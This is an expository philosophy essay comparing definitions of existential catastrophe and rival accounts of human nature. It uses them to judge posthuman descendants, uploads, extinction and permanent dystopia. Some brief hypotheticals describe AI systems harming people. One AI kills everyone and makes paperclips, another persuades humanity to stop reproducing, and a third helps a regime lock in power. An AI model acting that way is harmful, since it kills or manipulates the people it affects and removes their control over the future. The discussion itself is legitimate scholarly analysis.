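# What counts as existential catastrophe under rival accounts of human nature

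## Existential risk and the dispute over human nature

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will die out early or undergo a permanent change that destroys most of the value its future could have had. Writers on the subject usually have nuclear war, engineered viruses or badly designed artificial intelligence in mind, and few people doubt that those could end in catastrophe. People disagree more about other cases, because the idea depends on what humanity is and what is good for it, and people have never agreed on either.

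Suppose that in a few centuries everyone now living has descendants who are healthy, brilliant and no longer members of Homo sapiens. Parents made the changes gradually, for their children's sake. There was no war or plague, and the last Homo sapiens died of natural causes. Some people would call this a success, possibly the greatest in history, while others would call it the end of humanity, even without any mass death.

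Humanity's transhuman descendants might not understand why anyone would mourn the change. Goldin (2026), in *Human Nature and the Transhuman*, points out that the cyborgs of some later century "may well consider themselves human", and that their descent from present people could be as unbroken as ours from prehuman ancestors. Goldin still opposes such a future. So two people can agree on every biological fact about these descendants and still disagree about whether to mourn the change.

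### Why a catastrophe need not kill anyone

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) coined the term "existential risk" for risks whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the definition includes curtailed potential, a future in which nobody dies can count as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and called harm "terminal" if its victims never recover. For an individual, this includes death, severe permanent brain damage, and a life sentence in prison, which leaves the prisoner alive but takes away most of what their life could have held. An existential risk is a terminal risk for humankind as a whole. Permanent global totalitarianism would qualify, and the Alignment Forum's reference page *Existential risk* lists it as an example alongside extinction.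 A Nazi-style empire that fell after ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

Even extinction counts as an existential catastrophe only given a value judgement. Bostrom granted that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, then a humanity that recognised this and chose to die out would not have suffered a disaster. Hardly anyone contests the assumption that existing is no worse than not existing, but the concept of "potential" depends on assumptions that are much easier to contest.

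One of Bostrom's four classes of existential disaster is the "crunch", in which human life continues in some form but humankind permanently loses the chance to develop into posthumanity. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose basic capacities far exceed those of any present human. On a plain reading of the 2002 scheme, a peaceful and prosperous civilisation of ordinary humans that gave up this chance for good would be an existential disaster, even if it lasted a million years. Someone who thinks the human form is the thing worth keeping would regard that civilisation as close to the best possible outcome and a posthuman future as the disaster. The two sides could sincerely use the same word for opposite futures. This is partly because the word itself is loose. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, found it "not completely clear what this notion amounts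 to". But a more precise definition would not settle the whole dispute, because part of it is about human beings.

### Four jobs for one phrase

"Human" has two meanings that arguments about the far future tend to blur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) separates a biological use, for members of the species, from a moral use, for members of the community whose rights others must respect. "Human nature" is more ambiguous, with at least four uses. Kronfeldner's *Divide and Conquer* (2018) distinguishes three that matter to science: classifying, describing and explaining. In moral and political argument, people also use the term to set standards.

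Most biologists and philosophers of biology classify someone as human by descent. A child of human parents belongs to Homo sapiens whatever the child can or cannot do, so a person who never learns to speak or reason is as human as anyone else.

A description of human nature lists traits that humans typically have, such as walking on two legs, using language, having opposable thumbs and burying their dead. Such descriptions allow exceptions and go out of date. Kronfeldner (2024), in *Being Human is a Kaleidoscopic Affair*, remarks that burial is slowly dropping off the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's example that dark skin stopped being part of human nature about 7,000 years ago, if that is when skin colour began to vary across the species.

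An explanation of why humans have these traits is different from a description of the traits, because a cause is different from its effect. Networks of genes that regulate development help to explain why nearly everyone grows two lungs and one stomach. Reasoning is harder to explain, because it depends so heavily on what other people teach a child that no genetic blueprint could account for it alone.

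Finally, an account of human nature can set a standard of what is good for human beings. Aristotle's version is the model for most others. He argued that the function of an eye is to see, so a good eye is one that sees well. Likewise, the function of a human being is to exercise reason, so a good human life is one lived according to reason.

Each of these gives a different answer about the descendants. In classification, they no longer belong to our species, because the example stipulates that. Yet Kronfeldner notes that "human" can also name a social group, made up of all who can deal with one another in morally recognisable ways. In that sense the descendants might well be human, along with some of the humanoids of science fiction. In description, they resemble present people in some ways and not in others. In explanation, their genes and upbringing differ from ours. None of this establishes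 whether their world is a catastrophe or a triumph. That judgement requires a standard, which neither a family tree nor a list of typical traits supplies without further argument.

### Essentialism, and what survives without it

Essentialism is the view that every member of a kind must have certain properties, which make it a member. For example, every gold atom has 79 protons, and that is what makes it gold. Traditional essentialism about humans combined four claims about rationality: it is inborn, it makes someone human, it explains the rest of human life, and a normal human ought to display it. But members of a species vary, and species change. Kronfeldner reports that the only significant consensus in the recent philosophy of science on human nature is that this traditional picture is wrong.

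A person can give up essentialism as an account of who is human and still use human nature to guide judgements about the future, because they can still hold that it shows what is good for humans. Several moral philosophers do this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on human nature explains how.

Rosalind Hursthouse limits ethics to humans as they have been for a few thousand years and may remain for a while yet. On this view, one can say what flourishing is for such creatures without supposing that the species has an eternal essence. Michael Thompson argues that people grasp the human form of life from the inside, in understanding themselves as beings that breathe, eat and feel pain. Thompson compares judgements about this form of life with statements such as "the domestic cat has four legs", which a three-legged cat does not refute because it is a cat with a defect.

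Martha Nussbaum's account is the furthest from biology. She starts from an ethical judgement about which capacities are so central that a life without them would not be fully human. Her list includes play, humour, autonomy and practical reason. On this account, a child born to human parents but without most of its brain does not live a human life at all, although a biologist would classify the child as human. Nussbaum calls her position a kind of essentialism, but it is a claim about value, so evidence about genes or ancestry does not refute it.

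These positions have drawbacks. If human nature changes, as Hursthouse's approach allows, then what counts as flourishing may change with it, and the brilliant descendants may be flourishing by the only standard that applies to them. If ethical judgement decides which features belong to human nature, it is hard to say what the concept of human nature adds to that judgement. Goldin, who wants to use Nussbaum's method to set limits on technology, faces a similar problem. The method relies on what people across cultures and through history have valued. As brains and machines grow together, that consensus could shift by small steps until a merged, collective life seemed perfectly human to those living it. Goldin considers what would prevent this and replies, "I am afraid that I have no answer." This is a serious gap for anyone who wants the standard to bind people several centuries from now,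 though the standard can still be used to judge choices made today.

### Three families of accounts

Bioconservatives believe that radically changing the human form would destroy something that ought to be kept. The lawyer George Annas calls genetic enhancement a crime against humanity and wants a treaty to protect the species. Others care most about particular features of human life, such as vulnerability to ageing and death, or the ties between people. They disagree about how to know what to protect. Leon Kass treats widespread repugnance as evidence of a violation. Goldin, who accepts the label "bioconservative" a little reluctantly, replies that people not so long ago felt the same repugnance at interracial families. Nicholas Agar would allow enhancement up to about the present human maximum and forbid what goes far beyond it. The philosophers Roache and Clarke blame the stalemate in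 this debate largely on bioconservatives' habit of honouring intuitions about the special value of being human even when nobody can give the reasons behind them. This criticism fits Kass better than Goldin, whose aim is to find those reasons.

Transhumanists hold that humans may, and perhaps should, use technology to go beyond present human limits. They doubt there was ever a fixed human condition to protect, since people have been growing less vulnerable to their surroundings throughout history. Some argue from welfare that if longer and healthier lives are better, even longer and healthier ones are better still. Others, including Max More, treat the free exploration of new forms of life as good in itself, and so a reason for change even if nobody ends up happier. Some in the movement lean libertarian, but James Hughes wants liberal democracies to extend political rights to cyborgs and posthumans.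 Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson think empathy and fairness should improve before or alongside intelligence, because cleverer people with the same motives could do more damage.

On pluralist accounts, no single trait or form of life defines humanity or its good. Kronfeldner argues that the list of typical human features is long and that no fact about the world determines which ones are important. Someone who thinks migration made us human will point to the foot, whereas someone who thinks tools did will point to the thumb. In *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018), Kronfeldner recommends giving up the phrase "human nature" altogether. Kronfeldner's pluralism is about concepts, while other writers are pluralists about ideals. They distrust any official list of human virtues because of the history of imposed religious and political visions, and they trust people to shape their own ideals.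 A person can hold one kind of pluralism without the other, and can hold either while thinking that some futures would be terrible.

The families overlap. Nussbaum's capabilities leave room for many ways of living well, which sounds pluralist, but Goldin draws from them the bioconservative conclusion that people should not build a hive mind, because its members could no longer think or choose for themselves.

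### Who comes after, and how

The descendants in the opening example are posthumans. They are also successors, meaning beings, biological or artificial, that take humanity's place. A successor need not be a biological descendant of humans; an artificial intelligence that inherited an empty Earth would also be one. Belonging to a new species doesn't settle a being's moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on enhancement distinguishes the appearance of a new biological species from that of "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than present people, and warns that the debate often conflates the two. Uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer by copying the workings of the brain, is hard to place in these categories. People who agree on how the copying works may still disagree about whether the result is the same person, a successor, or neither.

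Three developments could make such questions practical. Human enhancement uses biomedical means to improve people's bodies or minds beyond what health requires, and over many generations it could produce the descendants in the example. Gradual disempowerment is the slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. It could happen without any change to human bodies. Merging with AI means joining human minds to artificial systems. Goldin notes that Elon Musk has named such a symbiosis as the ultimate goal of the brain-implant company Neuralink.

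## How existential catastrophe has been defined

Whether enhancement, disempowerment or merging with AI could be an existential catastrophe depends partly on what the term means, and philosophers have revised the definition several times since 2002. Every definition needs to specify whose future is at stake, what standard that future is compared with, how far it must fall short, and how permanent the shortfall must be. The published definitions tend to be explicit about one or two of these and vague about the others.

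### From posthumanity to technological maturity

Bostrom's 2002 paper counts the loss of "potential" alongside extinction. It doesn't define the term, but its four classes of disaster give a good idea of what he meant. In a bang, intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. In a shriek, a posthuman world achieves only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. This could happen if a single uploaded mind made itself vastly more intelligent than everyone else and arranged the world to suit itself. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Competition might cause this if minds that spent all their time on productive work drove out minds that kept some time for hobbies.

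Three of the four classes mention posthumanity, so the standard of comparison is a good posthuman future. Bostrom accepted the implication that it would also be an existential disaster if humanity never became posthuman because the technology proved too difficult. He called this "technological arrest".

Identifying a shriek requires first deciding what is desirable, and Bostrom gave an example of how much can depend on that decision. Most people now alive would rather not die. If a desirable posthuman world has to contain as many of them as possible, then even a smooth and peaceful transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because without a breakthrough in extending life, almost everyone alive today would have died before it. Bostrom left open the question of what is desirable.

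Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reworded the definition. In this version, a risk is existential if it could bring about the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or if it could cause "permanent and drastic destruction" of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. According to Greaves, this is probably the most cited definition.

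The word "premature" is needed because humanity will eventually die out, at the latest when the universe runs out of usable energy. Extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, Bostrom's term for capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. A civilisation that reached this stage, made good use of it for billions of years and then died out because physical limits made survival impossible would be an existential success.

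There are again four classes, but technological maturity also replaces posthumanity as the dividing line between them. Human extinction is the end of intelligent life before maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because civilisation collapses for good, levels off, or keeps collapsing and recovering until it dies out. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". It may never put its technology to good use. Machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich civilisation with nobody to enjoy the wealth. Or it may start well but be bound to degenerate, perhaps because humanity has split into factions that nothing can reunite. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but meets disaster later, possibly at the hands of hostile aliens. Bostrom thinks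 people today can do nothing about this last class except avoid the other three.

Bostrom also points out that extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive categories, whereas flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement of value. A world government that stopped technology at about the present level for as long as the Earth remained habitable would therefore count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, even if nearly everyone were happy under it. Bostrom can accept this because his definition does not require an existential catastrophe to be bad all things considered, so someone who admires the arrangement can accept the label and still deny that anything went wrong.

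Stagnation is a narrower category than it looks, though. A civilisation is mature if the advanced technologies are available to it, whether or not it uses them, so people who knew how to redesign themselves and irrevocably decided against it would not be stagnating. Under the 2002 scheme they would probably have been in a crunch. Under the 2013 scheme someone has to judge whether theirs is a flawed realization. Bostrom's remark that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology may be a catastrophe suggests he would lean towards saying it is.

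### Potential, left undefined

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This definition doesn't need to mention extinction separately, because extinction destroys that potential. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would destroy it too. "Humanity" includes any new kinds of moral agents that people create, according to a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

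Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* compares Ord's definition of existential catastrophe with Bostrom's and explains how much of humanity's potential Ord thinks must be destroyed. Ord leaves the threshold vague, but says that in an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". A remote chance of recovery can still exist. The post recommends defining existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, so that readers don't take "destruction" to mean total loss.

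Defining potential is harder. Ord holds that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far, merely locking in the present state would be a catastrophe. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child, who may not suffer at the time but loses a great deal in the long run. The analogy is persuasive because nearly everyone agrees on what education enables an adult to do, and that this is worth having. But nobody has seen a civilisation that has fulfilled its potential, and people disagree about whether its members should be human. Convergence Analysis notes that Ord deliberately did not define how the range of possible futures determines humanity's potential. That is understandable in a book for general readers, but it leaves the standard of comparison undefined.

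### From potential to expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) begin with the simplest definition, under which an existential catastrophe is the end of humanity's line of descendants. They describe a totalitarian regime that rules the whole Earth for thousands of years, using mass surveillance to prevent rebellion, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. By this definition the eruption is the catastrophe, although most of the harm came earlier, when the regime became inescapable.

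Bostrom's definition, which requires a permanent loss of potential, correctly places the catastrophe at the moment an inescapable totalitarian regime takes over the world. The definition is harder to apply if there is a slight chance of escape. If the regime's arrival doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes exactly the kind of event it was meant to cover. If it does count, and people eventually escape and recover, then the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this problem arises because potential comes in degrees.

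Their alternative counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large share of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. The regime's arrival destroys most of this value. If the last hope of escape later disappears, that is another existential catastrophe, because it destroys most of what was left. If people escape instead, expected value jumps back up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call this an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life may have been another example.

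This also changes the standard of comparison. They observe that Bostrom's definition uses the most optimistic future humanity could reach as the standard, so any failure to achieve something wonderful is a catastrophe. Their own definition uses humanity's prospects just before the event. A wonderful future that was never likely adds little to those prospects, so losing it is a small loss.

In a 2024 paper in *The Monist*, Greaves asks what "potential" could mean if it is to pick out the right events. One candidate is the value of the best future still possible. Taken literally, this never changes, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore anything, even an extinct humanity. The definition still fails if such remote possibilities are ignored, as Greaves shows with a case she calls a dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and will very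 probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future is still roughly as good as it was before the takeover, so by this definition humanity has lost hardly any potential. Yet nearly all the probability has moved from good futures to terrible ones, which is surely why people fear such a takeover.

Potential could instead mean the expected value if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this too. People worry about global dictatorship because they do not expect humanity to act well, and assuming ideal conduct rules the dictatorship out. That leaves plain expected value, and she thinks the definition would be less confusing if it used that term instead of "potential".

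Her test is an inequality:

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

Here E is the expected value of the future before the event, E(C) is the expected value if the event C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity immediately and painlessly dies out. The event is an existential catastrophe if the expected value it removes (the left side) is more than a fraction α of what extinction would remove (the bracket on the right). Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% would be a reasonable choice for α. She considers this looseness desirable because the concept itself is just as vague.

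When extinction is the yardstick, only differences in value matter, so people don't have to agree on which futures are worth exactly zero. But the test works only if early extinction would be enormously bad, which some people deny. The review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one such view, the procreation asymmetry, on which it is bad to create people whose lives are not worth living but not good to create people whose lives are. Someone who holds this view may conclude that a peaceful extinction would be an improvement. The right side of the inequality is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing passes the test for existential catastrophe. Greaves grants that people who think this way need a different yardstick, but leaves the details open. They still have a use for the concept, since they too can fear a permanent dystopia.

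Existential catastrophe could also be defined by actual outcomes rather than expected value, since people ultimately care about how things turn out. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. This slightly alters who is born later, and the chain of effects leads to a permanent tyranny a century on. Under the outcome-based definition, helping the pedestrian was an existential catastrophe. She finds this a little strange, though not absurd, and keeps the definition as a respectable alternative.

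### Causing a catastrophe and finding out about one

Greaves calculates expected values using evidential probabilities, which measure how likely things are given the evidence a particular person has at a particular time. One can then work out E(C) by conditioning or by counterfactual imaging. Conditioning means assuming that C is true and revising every other belief in light of it, whereas counterfactual imaging means assuming that C happens and revising only the beliefs about what it would bring about.

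The two methods give different answers in a case Greaves calls secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim. People organise a resistance and reasonably hope to win, but advanced AI has made the regime permanent, and only the inner circle knows this. Suppose everyone else puts the chance of permanence at 10%, and then finds out. Conditioning on the discovery raises that chance to nearly 100%, so expected value collapses and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Imaging leaves the chance at 10%, because finding out doesn't make the regime more permanent. In the other 90% of cases, the regime isn't permanent and the evidence people find is misleading. Imaging therefore counts the takeover as the catastrophe and the discovery only as evidence of it.

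Greaves prefers that answer, though she doesn't argue for it strongly, since the other answer would not lead anyone to misspend resources. It is also the more natural way to date a slow change. If people realised in the future that a loss of control had become irreversible long before, the catastrophe would be the loss, not the realisation.

Her remaining refinement is to restore the requirement that the loss be permanent. Without it, the definition could include a case in which a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, and then dies, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could be as great as from extinction. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic and is willing to exclude it for that reason, to keep attention on the cases people actually worry about. Her preferred definition is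 therefore "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". This would revive the puzzle about the slight chance of escape only if permanence meant that recovery is impossible. She means something weaker, that expected welfare is lower across the whole of the future, and a regime with a 1% chance of escape meets that condition.

Side by side, the definitions compare as follows.

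| Definition | Whose future | Compared with | Size of loss | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Earth-originating intelligent life | A good posthuman future | Drastic | Permanent |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Earth-originating intelligent life | Technological maturity, put to good use | Drastic | Permanent |
| Ord, 2020 | Humanity and any moral agents it gives rise to | Long-term potential, undefined | The greater part | At most a remote chance of recovery |
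| Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015 | Not specified | Expected value before the event | A large fraction | No requirement |
| Greaves, 2024 | Earth-originating intelligent, sentient life | Expected value before the event | More than α of what extinction would remove | Lasting across the whole future |

The word "sentient" in the last row affects how a takeover by unconscious machines is classified. For Bostrom it is a flawed realization, because intelligence continues. In Greaves's terms it would be a form of extinction, though she notes that it need not be a catastrophe if the machines went on to create many beings with good lives.

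### One formula, four sets of verdicts

The expected-value definitions leave open what is valuable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use "value" to mean "whatever it is we care about", and Greaves's inequality works with any assignment of values to futures.

Suppose four people agree that the long-run future could go four ways: only unmodified humans (probability 0.3), only posthumans (0.3), both living side by side (0.2), or early extinction (0.2). They all give extinction a value of 0 but disagree about the rest. The transhumanist cares mainly that there are posthumans. The bioconservative thinks a world without unmodified humans is as bad as extinction. The other two are pluralists, who most want both kinds to live side by side. The mild pluralist thinks a world with only one kind would still be fairly good, while the strong pluralist thinks it would be a poor remnant.

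In one hypothetical event, a future with only posthumans becomes certain. In another, a world authority permanently bans any transformation of human beings, which raises the probability of a future with only humans to 0.8 and leaves the probability of extinction at 0.2.

| Evaluator | Humans only | Posthumans only | Both | Starting expected value | Loss if only posthumans remain | Loss from the ban |
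|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | 10 | 100 | 90 | 51 | None (a gain) | 84% |
| Bioconservative | 100 | 0 | 40 | 38 | 100% | None (a gain) |
| Mild pluralist | 40 | 40 | 100 | 44 | 9% | 27% |
| Strong pluralist | 10 | 10 | 100 | 26 | 62% | 69% |

The transhumanist's starting expected value, for instance, is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 51. The ban reduces it to 0.8 × 10 = 8, a loss of 43 out of 51. Extinction is worth 0 to everyone, so it would remove the whole starting value, and the percentages in the table can therefore be used directly in the test.

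If α is one half, the transhumanist considers the ban an existential catastrophe and the posthuman future a great improvement, while the bioconservative holds the reverse. At the same α, the mild pluralist counts neither event as an existential catastrophe, and the strong pluralist counts both. All four accept the same definition and probabilities, and all would call extinction a catastrophe.

The two pluralists rank the futures in the same order and differ only on how much worse a world with one kind of being is than a world with two. This difference alone reverses both verdicts. The mild pluralist's case also shows how one event can affect both which kinds of beings exist and the risk of extinction. This person values humans alone and posthumans alone equally, yet the ban loses three times as much value as the certain posthuman future, because the posthuman future removes the 20% risk of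 extinction and the ban does not.

The verdicts also depend on the value of α and on how potential is defined. If α is 90%, the only catastrophe left in the table is the bioconservative's loss of 100%, and the ban no longer counts as one for the transhumanist. If α is one half but potential means the best possible future, either event cuts the mild pluralist's best future from 100 to 40. That is a loss of 60%, so the mild pluralist, who previously counted neither event as a catastrophe, now counts both.

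The starting probabilities also have a large effect. Suppose the transhumanist thought posthumans unlikely and gave 0.75 to humans only, 0.03 to posthumans only, 0.02 to both and 0.2 to extinction. The starting expected value would be 12.3, and the ban would remove only 35% of it. By this test, a transhumanist who doubts that posthumanity will ever come cannot call a ban on it an existential catastrophe. The ban also fails the test if it is likely enough to be repealed. Under the original probabilities, if repeal would fully restore the old prospects, the transhumanist's loss falls below one half once the chance of repeal exceeds about 41%.

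Greaves considers whether a purely descriptive definition would help people who disagree about values. They could then agree on which events are existential catastrophes and argue about how bad those events are, instead of agreeing that existential catastrophes are terrible and arguing about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either approach. All four evaluators could agree that a ban keeping technology well short of maturity belongs in Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation, even though the bioconservative would be glad of it. Under the expected-value test, the bioconservative would deny that the ban was a catastrophe.

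Someone who can't decide between the four evaluators still faces a risk, even if they know what will happen. Bostrom argues that a fully predictable outcome can be an existential risk if people reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. He imagines a reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best at the time but was dismally flawed.

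## What has to survive for humanity to survive

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Signatories included Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement doesn't specify what would go extinct, though most people would assume Homo sapiens. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions of humanity are both broader than that, so under either one humanity could outlast the species by billions of years. Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, argued that some of the signatories would not see the end of Homo sapiens as a great loss, provided the right beings took over.

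There are four main answers to what has to survive. The species answer is that humanity survives as long as there are members of Homo sapiens. The descent answer is that it survives as long as humans have descendants, whatever their species. The capacities answer requires only that some beings, human or not, continue to reason, act morally and make culture. The combined answer requires both human bodies and those capacities.

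### Some hard cases

The species answer, that humanity ends when the last Homo sapiens dies, is easy to apply. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2024), in *‘Humanity’*, doubts that many people would stick to this answer after considering several imaginary cases she presents.

In Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive. They can feed themselves and have children, but the population will never recover. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity is then over, and she doubts that anyone who works on existential risk would be comforted by the survival of a few happy people. She is surely right about that, but it doesn't show that humanity has ended. Bostrom and Ord both count an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe without calling it extinction. Someone could therefore accept the species answer, find the survivors' situation as bad as extinction,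 and still think that humanity had survived. Finneron-Burns adds that nobody can say how many people humanity requires, which she sees as a reason to look for another definition. Her own definition has the same problem, since nobody can say how much culture is enough.

Finneron-Burns's Stupid Virus case is more of a problem for the species answer. A virus spreads across the Earth and removes everyone's ability to reason. The victims still belong to Homo sapiens, but they will never again use complex language, compose music or discover anything. Some people think human extinction would be uniquely bad because it would end science, art and moral progress. She points out that these people have no reason to prefer the virus to extinction. Her claim is about humanity as a whole and doesn't imply that any victim has stopped being human.

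In Hell on Earth, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Finneron-Burns suspects most people would deny that humanity had survived. She says the case could also be described as one where humanity continues but has lost what made it valuable. That description seems better, because if people overthrew the government and began to live well again, it would be odd to say that humanity had come back into existence.

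Finally, she imagines that everyone uploads their mind to a machine, or that conscious AIs take over from humans. The machines do science, make art and have emotions. They don't fall ill or feel physical pain, so they may flourish more than humans ever did. On the capacities answer, humanity continues even though no human beings remain. On the descent answer, it is unclear whether humanity continues, because something that people built may or may not count as their descendant.

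The table gives the verdicts on these cases, and on the brilliant descendants from the opening example.

| Case | Species | Descent | Capacities | Bodies and capacities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A last few survivors | Survives | Survives | Ends, unless reason alone is enough | Ends |
| A virus that removes reason | Survives | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Hell on earth | Survives | Survives | Ends only if flourishing is required | Ends |
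| Uploads or AIs carry on science and art | Ends | Unclear | Survives | Ends |
| Brilliant descendants of a new species | Ends | Survives | Survives | Depends on which bodies are human |

Finneron-Burns defends the combined answer. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so on her view it ends in all four of her own cases. Her verdict on the brilliant descendants is less certain. She notes that "human" in the scientific sense covers the whole genus Homo, including Homo erectus and Homo habilis, but she uses the word only for Homo sapiens because the other species died out long ago. This simplification is harmless when discussing the past, but it could determine whether humanity survives in future cases, since a new species of Homo would have human bodies only in the wider sense.

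### Why bodies should matter

Finneron-Burns challenges her own definition by asking why it should matter that uploaded minds have no human bodies if they can reason, create and flourish. Including bodies in the definition doesn't answer this, because people can still ask why the definition should require them.

Leaving them out also has a drawback. Homo sapiens will almost certainly die out one day, so if only the capacities matter, people should perhaps put less effort into delaying extinction and more into building machines that can carry on afterwards. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues that humans should engineer their own extinction to free resources for artificial beings with better lives.

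Finneron-Burns suggests a reply based on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may not matter from the cosmic point of view which species does science, but humans feel a kinship with their own kind. In the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, Toby Handfield similarly argues that the main reasons to prolong the species will be partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. Handfield argues that impartial reasons will probably end up favouring an earlier end.

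Kinship can explain why people today would want their successors to be human. It doesn't obviously support another of Finneron-Burns's conclusions, that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out with no successors. Someone could agree that humanity has ended in both cases and still prefer a world full of happy uploads to an empty one. To rule out that preference, she would need to show that nothing of value survives humanity, which doesn't follow from a definition of humanity.

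### Extinction with and without successors

Torres distinguishes at least six kinds of human extinction, three of which matter for arguments about successors.

Terminal extinction happens when Homo sapiens disappears forever. In one of Torres's examples, genetic engineering produces a new posthuman species within a generation or two, and the remaining members of Homo sapiens then die out. Final extinction also requires that humans have no successors. A pandemic that killed everyone and left nothing to take their place would be an example. Normative extinction happens when humans have successors that lack something they ought to have. Bostrom's rich civilisation of unconscious machines would be an example.

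Suppose a badly designed AI kills everyone and then does nothing but make paperclips. On Torres's account, this is terminal and normative extinction but not final extinction, because the AI counts as a successor simply by coming after humans and continuing to exist.

On the species answer, humanity ends in all three kinds of extinction, since Homo sapiens is gone in each. On the capacities answer, humanity ends in final and normative extinction, but it can survive terminal extinction if the successors are good enough. On the descent answer, if anything people make counts as a descendant, humanity ends only in final extinction and would survive as the paperclip-making AI, which hardly anyone would accept. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill avoid this result by counting only descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, which brings in part of the capacities answer.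 On the combined answer, terminal extinction is enough to end humanity, at least if only Homo sapiens has human bodies. Humanity would also end in the Stupid Virus case, even though the species survives and has no successors, so none of the three kinds of extinction has occurred.

The word "ought" in the definition of normative extinction allows for a lot of disagreement. A bioconservative might think that beings who never age lack something essential to a good life. The bioconservative would then count a world of conscious, contented immortals as normative extinction, while a transhumanist would see it as a success. Both could accept Torres's classification and still place the same future in different categories.

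Torres objects that this ambiguity misleads the public. In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres calls it a "sneaky move" for transhumanists and longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) to campaign against human extinction while counting posthumans as part of humanity. The charge is unfair to Bostrom and Ord, who both state their broad definitions in print. It applies better to public statements like the one from 2023, which leave the word undefined, so people with opposite hopes can sign the same sentence.

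### Dying out and having died out

People can agree on what counts as extinction and still disagree about why it would be bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may fear a painful death without minding no longer existing. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but views differ on whether Being Extinct would be bad.

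On equivalence views, Being Extinct is neither good nor bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. Torres imagines an AI that uses good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children, and the species dies out over 120 years. If nobody suffers or dies early, people who hold an equivalence view have nothing to object to. One argument for this position is that nobody would be left for humanity's absence to harm.

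On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad as well, because of everything that will now never happen. The loss might be the happiness of future people. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that there could be 500 trillion of them if the species lasted another ten million years. The loss might also be the end of art and friendship, or of unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with celibacy, but thought that if everyone refused to have children it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

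Pro-extinctionists think it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing. Some believe life contains too much suffering, and others want to save the rest of nature from humans. Most oppose killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children.

In 1984, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, because that is where almost all the deaths occur. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the surviving 1% could rebuild civilisation, whereas killing everyone removes the entire future. All three views hold that a catastrophe gets worse as more people die, but they disagree about what changes when the last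 people die. On an equivalence view, extinction adds nothing bad beyond the deaths themselves. On a further-loss view, it adds a large further loss. A pro-extinctionist thinks the outcome is less bad if no one survives than if a few people do.

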